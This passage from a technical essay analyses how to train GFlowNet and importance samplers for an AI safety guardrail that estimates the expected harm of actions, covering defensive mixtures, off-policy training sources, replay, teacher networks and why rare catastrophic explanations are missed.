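An ε of 0.01 is nearly eight times the expected harm in the example, so 89% of the draws come from the plain posterior. With an ε of 0.0001, the share is 7%.

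With a fixed ε, the split also changes from one action to the next. If every harm score were a thousandth as large, an ε of 0.0001 would mean that almost 99% of the draws came from the plain posterior. This needn't be a flaw if the operator sets ε at the veto threshold. The split is exactly even when the expected harm equals ε, so the sampler would concentrate on harm when the action looked dangerous and act much like a plain sampler when it looked safe. If a hypothesis's own p × h reached the threshold, the sampler would still draw it at least half as often as under the pure tilted target.

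### How many draws a mixture needs

If a hypothesis has a share s of the draws, n draws include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. The table applies this formula to E and assumes perfectly trained samplers. The last column gives the typical error when a guardrail estimates expected harm from 100 draws with the usual shortcut of reweighting one set of draws so that the weights add up to 1.

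| Plain share (λ) | Share of D | Share of E | Draws for a 99% chance of seeing E | Error with 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 7.7% | 58 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 6.9% | 65 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 31.5% | 3.8% | 118 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 0.8% | 590 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 46,000 | 224% |

An equal mixture needs about twice as many draws as the tilted target to find E, which is a small number compared with 46,000. It also gives the table's best estimate of expected harm, with an error of 18%, close to the shortcut's theoretical minimum of 17%. The estimate is better because the plain half covers plausible hypotheses that the tilted target undersamples.

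*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) notes that as the plain share approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary sampling, with its high variance. In this example, that happens only when the share is very close to 1. Even at λ = 0.9, the mixture finds E about 80 times faster than the plain posterior does.

### What the plain share protects against

If the harm score mistakenly gives B a zero, the tilted target assigns B zero probability, but the mixture still assigns it at least λ times its plausibility of 0.089. At λ = 0.5, B makes up about 4.5% of the draws, and 100 draws have about a 99% chance of including it. If B's true harm probability were 0.5, the action's expected harm would be 35 times the guardrail's figure.

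Mixing protects an unlikely hypothesis much less. If the harm score wrongly gave D a zero, an equal mixture would draw D about once in 2,200 draws and would need about 10,000 draws to have a 99% chance of including it. With λ at 0.1, it would need about 51,000. So mixing mostly guards against wrong scores on plausible explanations, where a wrong score also does the most damage to the estimate.

Drawing B isn't enough to catch the mistake, either. If the guardrail looks up the same harm score, it gets the same zero and approves the action. The plain draws need a separate check, such as a slower simulation, a different model or a human reader. Without one, the plain share can still improve the estimate of average harm, but it can't correct a wrong score.

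### Defensive importance sampling

Statisticians developed this safeguard for simulating rare events. Hesterberg (1995) called it a defensive mixture in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. He tested it on a model of an electric utility's oil stocks. In the model, an oil shortage had a probability of about 0.003 per winter. Hesterberg changed the inputs so that demand rose and supply fell, then drew half the simulated winters from the changed model and half from the original.

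The mixture was about 25 times as efficient as ordinary simulation for estimating the average cost of a shortage. With the better estimation formulas, estimates of other quantities, such as the normal cost of holding oil, were about as accurate as before. Hesterberg reports that without the original model in the mixture, estimates of those other quantities would have been 20 to 3,000 times less efficient than ordinary simulation, depending on the formula.

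The reason lies in the weight that importance sampling gives each draw, here p(H)/m(H). Under the pure tilted target this ratio is Z/h, which has no upper limit. A hypothesis with a harm score of one in a billion would get a weight of 1.3 million if it ever turned up, and would swamp everything else. In the mixture, the tilted part can't be negative, so

m(H) ≥ λ × p(H), and therefore p(H) / m(H) ≤ 1/λ

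With λ at 0.5, no draw can have a weight above 2.

Owen (2018) gives an example in *Monte Carlo* of sampling without a cap on the weights. Owen wanted to estimate the chance that a ten-step software project takes more than 70 days, and first tried making every step four times as long on average. Of 10,000 simulated projects, one carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole set was equivalent to about five equally weighted draws. If a tenth of the draws had come from the original model, the cap would have kept the equivalent number of equally weighted draws at roughly 1,000 or more, though this alone wouldn't have made the estimate of the rare event accurate.

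Hesterberg also shows that when the weights are normalized to add up to 1, the variance with many draws is at most 1/λ times that of the same number of plain draws. This bound only ensures that the mixture won't do much worse than plain sampling, which is of limited use for a guardrail because plain sampling has a 224% error in the example. Actual performance is usually far better than the bound. In a small test with 40 draws, Hesterberg estimated the probability of an event in the top 1% of a bell curve. With the shortcut, draws from a distribution centered on that tail gave a mean squared error about 1.7 times that of plain sampling. Replacing a tenth of them with plain draws cut the error to a tenth of plain sampling's, and replacing half cut it slightly further.

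Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values when the tilted distribution fits poorly or when the estimate relies on the shortcut. Both conditions would often hold for a guardrail, so a λ near 0.5 seems a reasonable starting point.

When the tilted sampler is already excellent, mixing in plain draws adds noise. Owen and Zhou found a remedy in 2000, which *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) restates and extends. Each sampler's probabilities add to 1, so the average of q(H)/m(H) over draws from the mixture should also be 1 for each sampler q. If it comes out at 1.1 by chance, a regression can use that discrepancy to correct the harm estimate. With the best correction, the variance is no higher than if the estimator had used only the draws from the best sampler in the mixture, even though nobody knows in advance which sampler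 is best. If both samplers in the A to F example were perfect, the correction would remove the error entirely, as the separate estimates of Goliński and colleagues do.

The best λ also depends on how well the network has learned. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies a learned sampler mixed with a fixed distribution. One term in its bound is the learned sampler's error divided by the fixed distribution's share, and another grows with that share. The best fixed share is therefore larger when the sampler is poorly trained.

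The fixed distribution in that theorem is known exactly and gives every possible outcome some probability. A guardrail's plain sampler is normally another trained network, so the cap of 1/λ applies to whatever that network has learned, not to the true posterior. The prior might be a more dependable fixed distribution, if a program can draw hypotheses from it directly. In the earlier training example, D had a prior of 0.0001, so taking a tenth of the draws from the prior would produce D at least once per 100,000 draws on average, even if the networks had missed it. With a large dataset, however, the true explanation's prior may be so small that drawing from the prior makes no practical difference.

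### One network or two

Training one network on the summed reward, p × (ε + h), is the way to mix that takes the least compute. It needs about as much training as a sampler for the tilted target alone, but changing ε means retraining. The learned total is also less useful, because if the reward uses the normalized posterior, the total is ε plus the expected harm, and the guardrail has to subtract ε. With ε at 0.01 and an expected harm of 0.00129, the total is 0.01129, so a 5% error in the total produces a 44% error in the expected harm.

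Alternatively, engineers can train a plain sampler and a tilted sampler separately and choose between them at random, with set weights, before each draw. This roughly doubles the training and storage, although a guardrail that uses Goliński and colleagues' estimator needs both networks anyway. The operator can change λ without retraining. To reproduce an additive floor, the operator would choose each network with probability proportional to its total reward. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025) prove in *Boosted GFlowNets* that this rule is correct for sets of GFlowNets whose rewards add up to the target.

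Hesterberg recommends drawing a fixed number from each distribution instead of flipping a coin, and He and Owen note that this can lower the variance but never raise it. In the example, it saves only two draws out of 118 when looking for E. In the oil model, it quadrupled the efficiency of one of the inventory cost estimates.

The guardrail has to score each hypothesis with both networks to compute m(H), however it divides the draws. Owen points out a formula that needs less computation because it uses only the probability from the network that produced the draw, but its variance is higher. This formula would also remove the cap on the weights, because a draw from the tilted network would again have a weight of Z/h.

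*Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (2023) proves that a single GFlowNet policy can reproduce a mixture of several trained ones exactly. In practice, this requires training a classifier on partly built objects from the trained policies. A guardrail that only needs samples would gain nothing from the combined policy, since it can get the same distribution by picking one of the trained policies at random for each sample, with probabilities equal to the mixture weights.

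The remaining option is one network that takes λ as an input. *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Carter, Elvira and Whitammer, 2026) gives some reason to think a single network can serve a family of targets. The researchers trained one network across many funnel-shaped distributions of different widths, and it learned to adjust its proposals to each one. In 50 dimensions, its weighted samples were worth about 13% as many perfect draws, compared with less than 0.1% for the three methods without training. These were smooth numerical distributions that differed in a single setting, so rival explanations could be much harder to sample.

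The network needs only an input with two settings, "plain" (λ = 0) and "tilted" (λ = 1), because every mixture is a combination of these two extremes. To sample from a mixture in between, we can choose the setting with a weighted coin toss. This simplification doesn't work for targets that raise the harm score to different powers.

da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026), in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, train shared networks of this kind, with the index of the component as an extra input. A training step took about as long as for an ordinary GFlowNet. When they choose which component to train next, they mostly do so in proportion to its total reward, with a small uniform share for the rest. That rule would suit a guardrail badly. The tilted reward in the example totals 0.00129 and the plain posterior totals 1, so without the uniform share the tilted component would get about one training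 step in 780. Engineers would have to set the split themselves.

### Modes that both networks miss

Using two networks offers the most protection if they miss different explanations. The tilted network misses explanations whose harm it scores too low, and the plain network rarely samples explanations with low plausibility. But both are trained on the same prior and data and probably build hypotheses the same way, so both may miss an explanation that takes many unusual steps to build.

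Dall'Antonia and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of shared failure is common. They trained GFlowNets to walk 30 steps on a 31-by-31 grid with reward in separate regions. In one task the reward formed two rings, and a single network learned the inner ring and missed the outer one. The final errors differed by less than 1% across six runs, so the other runs presumably missed the same ring. Training a second network in the same way and mixing the two would have achieved very little.

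Instead, they froze the first network partway through and trained a second on whatever reward the first hadn't accounted for. No reward remained in the inner ring, so the second network found the outer one. With the same total number of training epochs, the error fell by about 85%.

The method did less well at designing antimicrobial peptides (short protein fragments that kill microbes). One version found about 60,000 distinct promising peptides at the highest noise setting, compared with about 5,000 for a single network, but another version found only 163. Adding networks also slows training, because training each new one must account for all the earlier ones. The slowdown is smaller for text, where each hypothesis can be built in only one order.

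The harm-tilted target already has this form. If a perfect plain network supplies the ε × p part of the summed reward, exactly p × h remains. To look for explanations that both networks miss, engineers would need a third network, trained on the part of the reward that neither of the others supplies. If D were the main explanation they missed, it would also account for most of the remaining reward, but the third network would still have to draw D before learning from it.

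da Silva and colleagues separate their components more forcibly, by allowing each to build only certain objects. One of their tasks was to find causal diagrams, including ones with hidden common causes, that fit a dataset. Dividing the diagrams by their number of connections improved exploration and sped up training. These diagrams are explanations of data, so the result is more relevant to a guardrail than most, although it involves no harm score. Engineers couldn't easily divide hypotheses by harm in the same way. The network would have to know, halfway through writing a hypothesis, whether the finished version could still predict harm, and da Silva and colleagues prove that questions of this kind are computationally intractable in general.

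A mixture can't produce anything that all of its components miss. In the earlier example of a tilted network copied from a plain one that had missed D, D's share was still only one in 530,000. An equal mixture of the two would draw D about once in a million tries, when it should draw D nearly one time in three. D's correct weight would be about 950, far above the supposed cap of 2, because the plain network doesn't match the posterior.

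The draws may not show the gap. Hesterberg makes this point about the oil model, where a shortage could come from one terrible month or from several bad ones. A sampler tilted toward only one of these routes might never draw the others, so the large weights that would reveal the problem would not appear. Hesterberg's more elaborate version had a separate tilted component for every combination of the three winter months, which raised the efficiency for shortage costs from about 25 times that of ordinary simulation to more than 200 times. A guardrail could similarly have one tilted sampler for explosions and another for poisonings. Owen notes, though, that such mixtures cover only the ways of failing "that we know of".

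Owen's slides also show a sampler that adapts to its own results. It was estimating the probability that at least one of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. Either variable is equally likely to do so, but the sampler moved toward one case, never found the other, and gave about half the correct answer. A defensive share wouldn't have fixed this, because each case has a probability of about one in a billion under the original distribution. Even if half of the sampler's 10,000 draws had come from that distribution, they would almost certainly not have included the case it missed.

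## Off-policy training and where the training hypotheses come from

A mixture can't help when all its networks miss the same explanation, so that explanation has to enter training from somewhere else. Training is on-policy when a sampler learns only from its own draws, and off-policy when some of the hypotheses come from another source. The trajectory balance loss works unchanged in both cases. It compares the probability the sampler gives a hypothesis with the hypothesis's reward, and a program can compute both whether the hypothesis came from the sampler, a search program or a book.

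### What a sampler learns from its own draws

In the running example, hypothesis E has a plausibility of 0.0001 and a harm score of 0.99, and the product target gives it a probability of 0.077. Suppose the sampler gives it 10^(−9). The logarithms of those two probabilities differ by about 18, so the squared error is about 330. But the sampler draws E only once in a billion tries, so E's expected contribution to the average loss is 330 × 10^(−9), or about 3 × 10^(−7).

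Whitammer and colleagues noticed, when they proposed trajectory balance, that on-policy training follows the slope of a well-known quantity. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, proved this more generally. When the hypotheses come from the sampler's own distribution q, the average slope of the loss is

2 × Σ q(H) × [ log q(H) − log target(H) ] × ∇ log q(H)

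where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's weights. This is twice the derivative of

KL(q ‖ target) = Σ q(H) × log [ q(H) / target(H) ]

An error in log Z adds the same constant to every bracket, which makes no difference on average because the probabilities always sum to 1.

This quantity is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over what the sampler already produces. If the sampler almost never produces E and scales up everything else to compensate, the reverse KL is only about 0.08, however small q's probability for E gets. The forward KL, KL(target ‖ q), averages over the target instead. It is about 1.3 when q's probability for E is 10^(−9), and it keeps growing as that probability shrinks. Engineers can't minimize the forward KL directly because that requires draws from the target, which the sampler is being trained to produce.

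The neglect is also self-reinforcing. In their work on boosting, Dall'Antonia and colleagues describe how a sampler finds the easy modes and then draws more of its training data from them, which makes it more likely to sample them again.

One response is to change the loss. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, derive a loss whose on-policy slope matches the forward KL. If Δ is log q − log target, the loss is

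e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1

For E this is about 77 million, so its expected contribution to on-policy training rises from 3 × 10^(−7) to 0.077. But the sampler still draws E only once in a billion tries, and that one draw adds 77 million to the loss. On a small grid with a mode in each of its four corners, a sampler trained with Fawkes and Hartford's loss found the modes sooner than one trained with ordinary trajectory balance, while one trained with a loss altered in the opposite direction got stuck at the first mode it found. When Fawkes and Hartford trained samplers of molecules, their loss had to stay much closer to the ordinary one for training to be stable.

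*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* keeps the ordinary loss and adds a term that raises the probability of any draw the sampler produces too rarely. On a target shaped like two rings, this cut the final error from 0.639 to 0.110, where 1 means no overlap with the target, and took little extra computation. But this method, too, can only act on a hypothesis after it has been drawn.

### What one supplied copy does

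If a program puts one copy of E into a batch of 100 hypotheses, E's squared error adds 3.3 to the batch's average loss, and the optimizer starts to raise E's probability. Once that probability reaches about one in a hundred, the sampler draws E about once per batch by itself, and the copies added by the program matter much less.

Supplying E repeatedly doesn't raise the probability that the sampler should learn for it. Fawkes and Hartford prove that the solution stays the same under any source that can produce everything the target can. The source determines how often training evaluates the loss on each hypothesis, and the reward determines the hypothesis's correct probability. By contrast, imitation makes every example more likely, good or bad, and Lee and colleagues' prompt sampler began by imitating existing toxic prompts. Under trajectory balance, a far-fetched member of F supplied for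 training ends up at its correct probability, about 8 × 10^(−10).

Older methods that minimize the reverse KL directly don't have this property. *Generative Flow Networks*, a 2025 treatment of GFlowNet theory, explains that they must multiply each outside draw by q(H) divided by the source's probability for H. If the source supplies E one time in a hundred, the multiplier is 10^(−7), which cancels nearly all of the correction. When the source produces a hypothesis much less often than q does, the multiplier is huge and the updates become very noisy.

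Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues measured the difference on causal diagrams. They generated 100 observations from a random diagram, listed every possible diagram and computed the exact posterior. They chose the amount of data so that the posterior would have many modes. The table gives the distance between each trained sampler and that posterior, where 0 is a perfect match:

| Variables in the diagram | Trajectory balance, own draws | Trajectory balance, exploratory draws | Reverse KL, exploratory draws |
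|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.0000004 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.123 | 0.000009 | 0.605 |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.0005 | 0.656 |

This benchmark is probably the closest to a guardrail's problem, because its diagrams explain data. But it has no harm score, and there are only about 29,000 diagrams with five variables, so a fairly crude exploration method can reach most of them.

### When the network can't fit every hypothesis

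The proof that the source of the training hypotheses doesn't matter assumes a network that can give every hypothesis exactly the right probability. A real network has limited capacity and can't get every probability right, so the source determines which errors it corrects. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues describe the source as a set of weights on the errors.

Suppose a network can't distinguish E from one of the far-fetched explanations in F, so it must give both the same probability. With log Z at its correct value, the loss is smallest when the logarithm of that shared probability is the average of the logarithms of the two correct probabilities, weighted by how often each hypothesis comes up in training. If E comes up nine times as often, the shared probability is about 0.012. If they come up equally often, it is about 0.000008, and the sampler will almost never propose E. So an engineer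 who fills the training set with far-fetched disasters to avoid missing any could make the sampler miss a realistic one.

A sampler can therefore find more modes and still fit the target worse. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) tested samplers that favored high-reward objects during training. They found more modes, and found them sooner, but fitted the target worse on every dataset except one. That trade-off might be acceptable for a guardrail that vetoes an action when it finds a single dangerous explanation, but it would be more concerning for one that estimates expected harm from the sampler's learned Z.

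This is also a reason to keep some of the sampler's own draws in every batch. They are the easiest way to find hypotheses that the sampler produces too often, which outside sources might never supply. *Data-to-Energy Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) mostly uses stored and refined samples for 80% of training and the sampler's own draws for the rest.

### A benchmark with known modes

Researchers can only count missed modes if they know where all the modes are, so many comparisons use artificial grids. Kim, Choi and colleagues built one designed to mislead samplers in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024). The sampler starts in a corner and moves outward one step at a time. The best squares have a reward of about 2 and lie behind regions where the reward is almost zero. The sampler can get stuck in an area in the middle where the reward is about 0.1.

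The table shows averages over five runs. The two-dimensional grid has 256 squares on each side, and the four-dimensional one has 32.

| Training source | Best squares found, 2 dimensions | Distance from target, 2 dimensions | Best squares found, 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own draws only | 734 | 1.74 | 17 |
| With random exploration | 673 | 1.75 | 24 |
| With replay of high rewards | 2,165 | 1.55 | 120 |
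| With replay of large errors | 2,055 | 1.71 | 47 |
| With a teacher network | 2,453 | 0.94 | 247 |

The source of the training hypotheses clearly matters a lot. But under the reward formula, the four-dimensional grid has 1,296 best squares, so even the teacher found fewer than a fifth of them. Its distance from the target there was also almost the same as when the sampler trained only on its own draws. The best squares lie in 16 separate clusters, and the counts don't show how many clusters each method reached. The clusters matter more for a guardrail, since neighboring squares are more like variants of one explanation.

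### Random exploration

The simplest source of training hypotheses is the sampler itself with some randomness added. At each step of building a hypothesis, the program sometimes replaces the network's choice with a random one. Alternatively, it tempers the network's probabilities, which makes them more even across the possible choices.

Whether this finds E depends on why the sampler rarely generates it. Suppose the network builds a causal diagram through yes-or-no choices about arrows, and a coin flip replaces one choice in ten. If E's probability is 10^(−9) because of a single choice that the network almost never makes, the coin flips produce that choice about one time in 20. If it is that low because of six choices that each have a probability of one in 32, all six come up together only about once in four million tries. Compared with the coin flips, tempering with a power of one half works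 better for the six choices, raising E's probability to about one in 80,000, and worse for the single choice, raising it to about one in 32,000.

Random choices also spoil the rest of the hypothesis. If the program picks each token at random with probability 0.1, a 200-token explanation has about a 7 × 10^(−10) chance of containing no random tokens. Nearly every explanation it sampled would be gibberish with a negligible reward. That rate of exploration might suit short diagrams, but not written explanations.

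On the two-dimensional grid, random exploration found slightly fewer of the best squares than on-policy training. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a sampler has nearly collapsed onto a few modes, the other modes are improbable under both the sampler and the random choices, so mixing the two achieves little.

### Replay and the first catastrophe found

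A replay buffer stores finished hypotheses with their rewards and reuses them in later batches. This saves computation when the harm score comes from a slow simulation, because the simulation doesn't have to run again. It also lets the sampler keep learning from a useful hypothesis that it rarely draws. If the sampler draws E once in a long run, a single update may change little, but the buffer can supply E hundreds of times afterward.

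Programs usually prioritize stored items by reward or by the size of the sampler's error. On the four-dimensional grid, prioritizing by reward found 120 of the best squares, and prioritizing by error found 47. Kim and colleagues got the opposite result on a smooth target with 25 separate peaks. On a coverage measure where a perfect sampler scores 0, training on the sampler's own draws scored 18.3, replay by reward 12.1, replay by error 1.8 and the teacher 0.1. On a smaller grid, replay by reward found all 676 of the best squares but doubled the distance from the target. I know of no rule for predicting which priority will suit a given target.

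 Both runs of evidence do agree that replaying something beats relying on own draws alone.

Replay can't find new hypotheses, though, because a hypothesis has to be sampled once before the buffer can store it. It can also slow the search for them. Suppose the sampler has learned everything except E. D now makes up 68% of its draws and has the highest reward of any hypothesis, so a buffer that stores every draw and prioritizes reward fills up with copies of D. In the ideal case these copies do no damage, since the loss on D is zero once its probability is right, but they add no training signal and take up places in the batch that could have gone to something new. If the network has limited capacity, they also make training prioritize accuracy on D over accuracy on anything else.

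Storing each hypothesis only once helps more with diagrams than with text, because a sentence like "the valve feeds gas into the tank" has hundreds of paraphrases that the program would have to recognize as the same explanation. Prioritizing errors moves training away from D as soon as the sampler has learned it. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) addresses the lasting influence of early finds by resetting the network's weights during training while keeping the buffer and the learned log Z. The new network then learns from everything in the buffer at once, instead of starting with whatever the old one found first.

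### Local search and Markov chain Monte Carlo

A program can also look for new hypotheses near the stored ones. Kim and colleagues' version removes the last few pieces of a hypothesis, rebuilds them at random, and keeps the result if its reward is high enough. If the proposals are symmetric, the Metropolis rule from MCMC always accepts an improvement, and accepts a hypothesis with a tenth of the current one's reward one time in ten.

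The harm-tilted target makes this search much easier in the plant example. Reversing one arrow turns the relief-valve explanation into the feed-valve explanation. Under the plain posterior, the search would accept that change about once in a thousand tries. Under the harm-tilted target, the feed-valve explanation has nine times the reward of the relief-valve explanation, so the search accepts the change immediately.

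If the program could only delete or add an arrow, it would first have to accept a diagram with no link between the valve and the pressure. That diagram explains the logs so badly that the search might never accept it. Removing and rebuilding the arrow in one move avoids this problem. There may be no such shortcut when a catastrophic explanation differs from the familiar ones in many places at once. The search then faces the problem Jain and colleagues warn about, that crossing between distant modes can take exponentially long.

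*Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) runs the search only occasionally, on a large buffer, so it adds little computation to training. For each refined sample, the program traces a possible construction backward and trains the network on it. The search follows the gradient of the reward, which exists for numerical settings but not for sentences or diagrams. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) adapts the approach to discrete objects by refining stored samples with a few MCMC steps. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* instead uses a separate searcher to fill the buffer before the network starts to learn. This is an advantage for a guardrail because the searcher doesn't have to start from what the network already produces.

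### Teacher networks

Kim and colleagues' teacher is a second GFlowNet that learns to propose objects on which the first one, the student, has a large error. Its reward is roughly

(student's squared error) × R(H)^α

with the error multiplied by 20 if the student produces the object too rarely. Each batch comes from the student, the teacher or a replay buffer, and both networks train on it. As the student corrects its errors, the teacher's reward for those objects falls and it moves on. Unlike a buffer, the teacher can propose objects that neither network has drawn before, if the student's errors follow a pattern.

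The power α matters even more for harmful explanations than on a grid. Suppose the student gives each of the million members of F a probability of 10^(−14), which is also far too low, so each has a squared error of about 130. With α at 0, the reward doesn't affect what the teacher proposes. It proposes E about once in 400,000 tries, and nearly all its other proposals come from F. E makes up 2.5% of the proposals with α at 0.5, and more than 99% with α at 1. So a teacher for a harm-tilted sampler should probably use a power close to 1.

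Noisy harm scores would cause a different problem. If a hypothesis scores 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half, its average squared error can't fall below about 12, so a teacher would keep proposing it even after the student had learned it as well as possible. Averaging several scores, as before, would reduce the problem.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues object that such teachers waste proposals on regions the student already covers well. Their explorer has a simpler target, which is proportional to the reward, or a power of it, wherever the student's probability is too low by more than a set factor (five in most of the reported settings), and zero elsewhere. If the student were missing E and all of F, a target proportional to the reward itself would give E 99% of the draws, because F's total reward is so small. This suits a harm-tilted sampler. But if the student and the explorer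 have both collapsed onto the same hypotheses, training pushes the explorer away from them without directing it toward E in particular.

*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* compares several of these methods on short protein fragments, counting distinct ones that a classifier rates as very likely to kill microbes:

| Method | Distinct fragments found |
|---|---|
| Added term for underproduced draws | 11,637 |
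| Explorer that avoids covered regions | 2,674 |
| Teacher network | 218 |
| Trajectory balance, own draws | 111 |
| Pairwise loss without Z | 107 |

The teacher does much worse here than on Kim and colleagues' grid, and removing Z makes no difference, although it helped Kwon and colleagues' prompt sampler. The explorer beat the winning method in one of the four runs. Each comparison also comes from the team that proposed its winning method, so the ranking is less certain than the general finding that on-policy training misses a great deal. Adding more networks doesn't reliably help either. In *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026), a mixture trained on its own draws had a clear advantage on only one of three grid rewards, where it found 100 modes, compared with 17 for networks that didn't communicate.

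### Draws from the plain posterior

A guardrail may already have a sampler for the plain posterior, and its draws can help train the harm-tilted one. E has a plausibility of 0.0001, so a good plain sampler produces it about once in 10,000 draws. That is 100,000 times as often as the faulty harm-tilted sampler in the example. In a training run, 250,000 plain draws would include E about 25 times and D about 225 times, and a replay buffer could then keep supplying both.

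Far-fetched explanations hardly ever appear in this source, which is an advantage, because all of F together has a plausibility of one in a million. The drawback is that a catastrophe with a plausibility of 10^(−8) hardly ever appears either, and neither does anything the plain sampler misses. Another source can still supply what is missing because, unlike in relative trajectory balance, the plain sampler's mistakes don't enter the target.

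### Explanations that people have already written

The human theories that Bengio suggested as a source might come from accident reports, safety reviews and scientific papers. A program would use each one like this:

1. It translates the text into the form of hypothesis that the sampler builds, such as a causal diagram.
2. It computes the prior, the likelihood and the harm score for the proposed action.
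3. It traces the hypothesis backward into construction steps, for example by removing one arrow at a time at random until none are left.
4. It computes the sampler's probability for those steps in forward order and applies the usual loss.

For a text hypothesis, the program can skip the third step and read off the probability of each token in turn.

Translating reports into specific claims is likely to be the hard part. A report about a mislabeled valve at another plant doesn't mention this plant's tank, so a person or another AI has to turn it into the claim that this valve feeds gas. Bengio proposes training the system to favor hypotheses that convert into natural language and back with little error. This would also let people read what the sampler produces.

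Supplying a theory once doesn't guarantee that the sampler will keep it, because a network of limited capacity can lose it during later training. Engineers can check for this by computing the probability the network assigns to any written hypothesis and comparing it with the reward, which takes one calculation instead of a billion draws from the sampler.

Human theories also affect the target itself. Bengio points out that a known theory has a short description, because a hypothesis can refer to an encyclopedia entry or a paper instead of spelling it out. If a reference to one of a million entries takes 20 bits, the theory's prior is about one in a million. A new theory that takes 200 bits to write out has a prior of about 10^(−60). This helps the sampler find dangers that people have already described, but makes it even less likely to consider new ones. The prior would also favor a well-known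 story about sabotage over an original one. Bengio expects the data to eliminate conspiracy theories, but a well-known story that fits the plant's logs as well as the truth does would keep the advantage of its short description.

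## Which catastrophic explanations are found and which are missed

A trained sampler may produce one explanation constantly and never produce another that is equally plausible and predicts equal harm. As *Mixture of GFlowNets* points out, reaching an object with probability ε takes about 1/ε draws, so the modes that matter in practice are the ones a realistic number of draws can reach. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) recommends GFlowNets for generating financial crises partly because they keep every mode within their range, but this is true only in the formal sense that the network never gives a step a probability of exactly zero.

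### Distance from the starting network

Suppose two catastrophic explanations have the same reward, and both need choices that the starting network makes only one time in ten. The first explanation needs three of these choices and the second needs eight. In a million draws, the first comes up about a thousand times, and the second has about a 1% chance of coming up at all.

Long hypotheses are at a similar disadvantage. Dall'Antonia and colleagues note that a randomly initialized sampler that can stop at any point seldom reaches the distant modes. If the sampler stops with probability one third after each piece, it gets past ten pieces about once in 58 tries and past 40 about once in 11 million.

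A sampler that starts as a language model will also probably propose the kinds of accident that people often write about before it proposes a mistake in this plant's drawings. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that, during training, different texts also come to have nearly identical beginnings and texts become systematically too short or too long. If 999 hypotheses in 1,000 begin with a valve failure, only one is left for all other explanations, including a faulty pressure gauge.

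### Gradual and sudden rises in harm

Suppose a disaster at the plant requires three conditions. The valve feeds gas, the gauge is stuck and the emergency vent is blocked. Each condition makes the explanation ten times less plausible. In one version of the plant, each condition also makes harm 20 times more likely, so the harm score climbs from 0.0001 to 0.8 in three steps. In the other version, it stays at 0.0001 until all three conditions hold and then jumps to 0.8. The table shows plausibility times harm, relative to the explanation with none of the conditions:

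| Conditions in the explanation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Sudden rise | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 8 |

The full explanation has the same reward in both versions. With the gradual rise, each added condition raises the reward, so both a local search and the network move toward the full explanation. With the sudden rise, each of the first two conditions lowers the reward. A search using the Metropolis rule would accept both in a row only about once in a hundred tries, and the network would learn from its own draws to avoid them. Sudden rises may well be common in practice, because engineers add backup systems so that nothing terrible happens until several things fail together.

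A missing slope is less of a problem if the catastrophes follow a pattern. *Mixture of GFlowNets* compares several rewards on large grids, with the total number of draws held fixed. On one grid, a parity rule scattered the modes with no slope leading to them, but the same rule held everywhere, so finding a few modes helped a network find the rest. Networks that divided the grid among themselves and exchanged draws kept their coverage as their number grew, while coverage by independent networks, or by many machines training one shared network, fell by as much as a factor of ten. On a grid with a few tiny, isolated modes, no method gained from more networks, because it was hard to reach any mode at all.

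### The first explanation found

As Dall'Antonia and colleagues explained, a sampler that has found one catastrophe draws it more often and learns mostly from it, so chance can have a large effect early in training. In their peptide experiments, a single network without added noise found an average of 33 distinct promising peptides. At a low noise setting, the average over five runs was about 70,000 with a standard deviation of about 105,000, so a few runs must have found far more than the others.

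Retraining from a new random start can correct bad luck of this kind, but it can't do much about a mode that is hard to reach from every start, such as the outer ring that Dall'Antonia and colleagues' single networks missed. *Mixture of GFlowNets* also includes a plant-breeding task with 1,024 known best combinations of wheat genes. With the same total number of draws, one shared network trained on 64 machines found 20% of them, 64 independent networks found 31%, and 64 networks that divided the search space and exchanged draws found 39%, which still left more than 600 undiscovered.

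### A thousand wordings of one catastrophe

The Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues expresses hypotheses as natural-language statements, which can have many equivalent wordings. Suppose two catastrophic explanations each deserve a plausibility of 0.001 and have a harm score of 0.9, but one has a thousand wordings and the other has one. If the thousand wordings split their explanation's plausibility equally, each gets 0.000001, and a sampler trained on the product of plausibility and harm score draws the two explanations equally often.

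If the program instead gives every wording the full 0.001, the first explanation's total weight rises to 1. The sampler then draws the other explanation about once in 1,001 draws. A guardrail needs about 4,600 draws, instead of seven, to have a 99% chance of seeing it. Under a prior based on length, a thousand equally long wordings have the same effect as making the explanation ten bits shorter.

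Extra wordings also distort the estimate of expected harm. Suppose the remaining plausibility, 0.998, belongs to one harmless explanation with a single wording. The correct expected harm is 0.0018, but after normalization, the extra wordings raise the estimate to 0.45. The reverse case is more dangerous. If the harmless explanation has a thousand wordings and the two catastrophes have one each, the estimate falls to about two in a million. The problem disappears if every explanation has the same number of wordings, but vague explanations, such as the sabotage one, will usually have more.

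### Merging equivalent hypotheses

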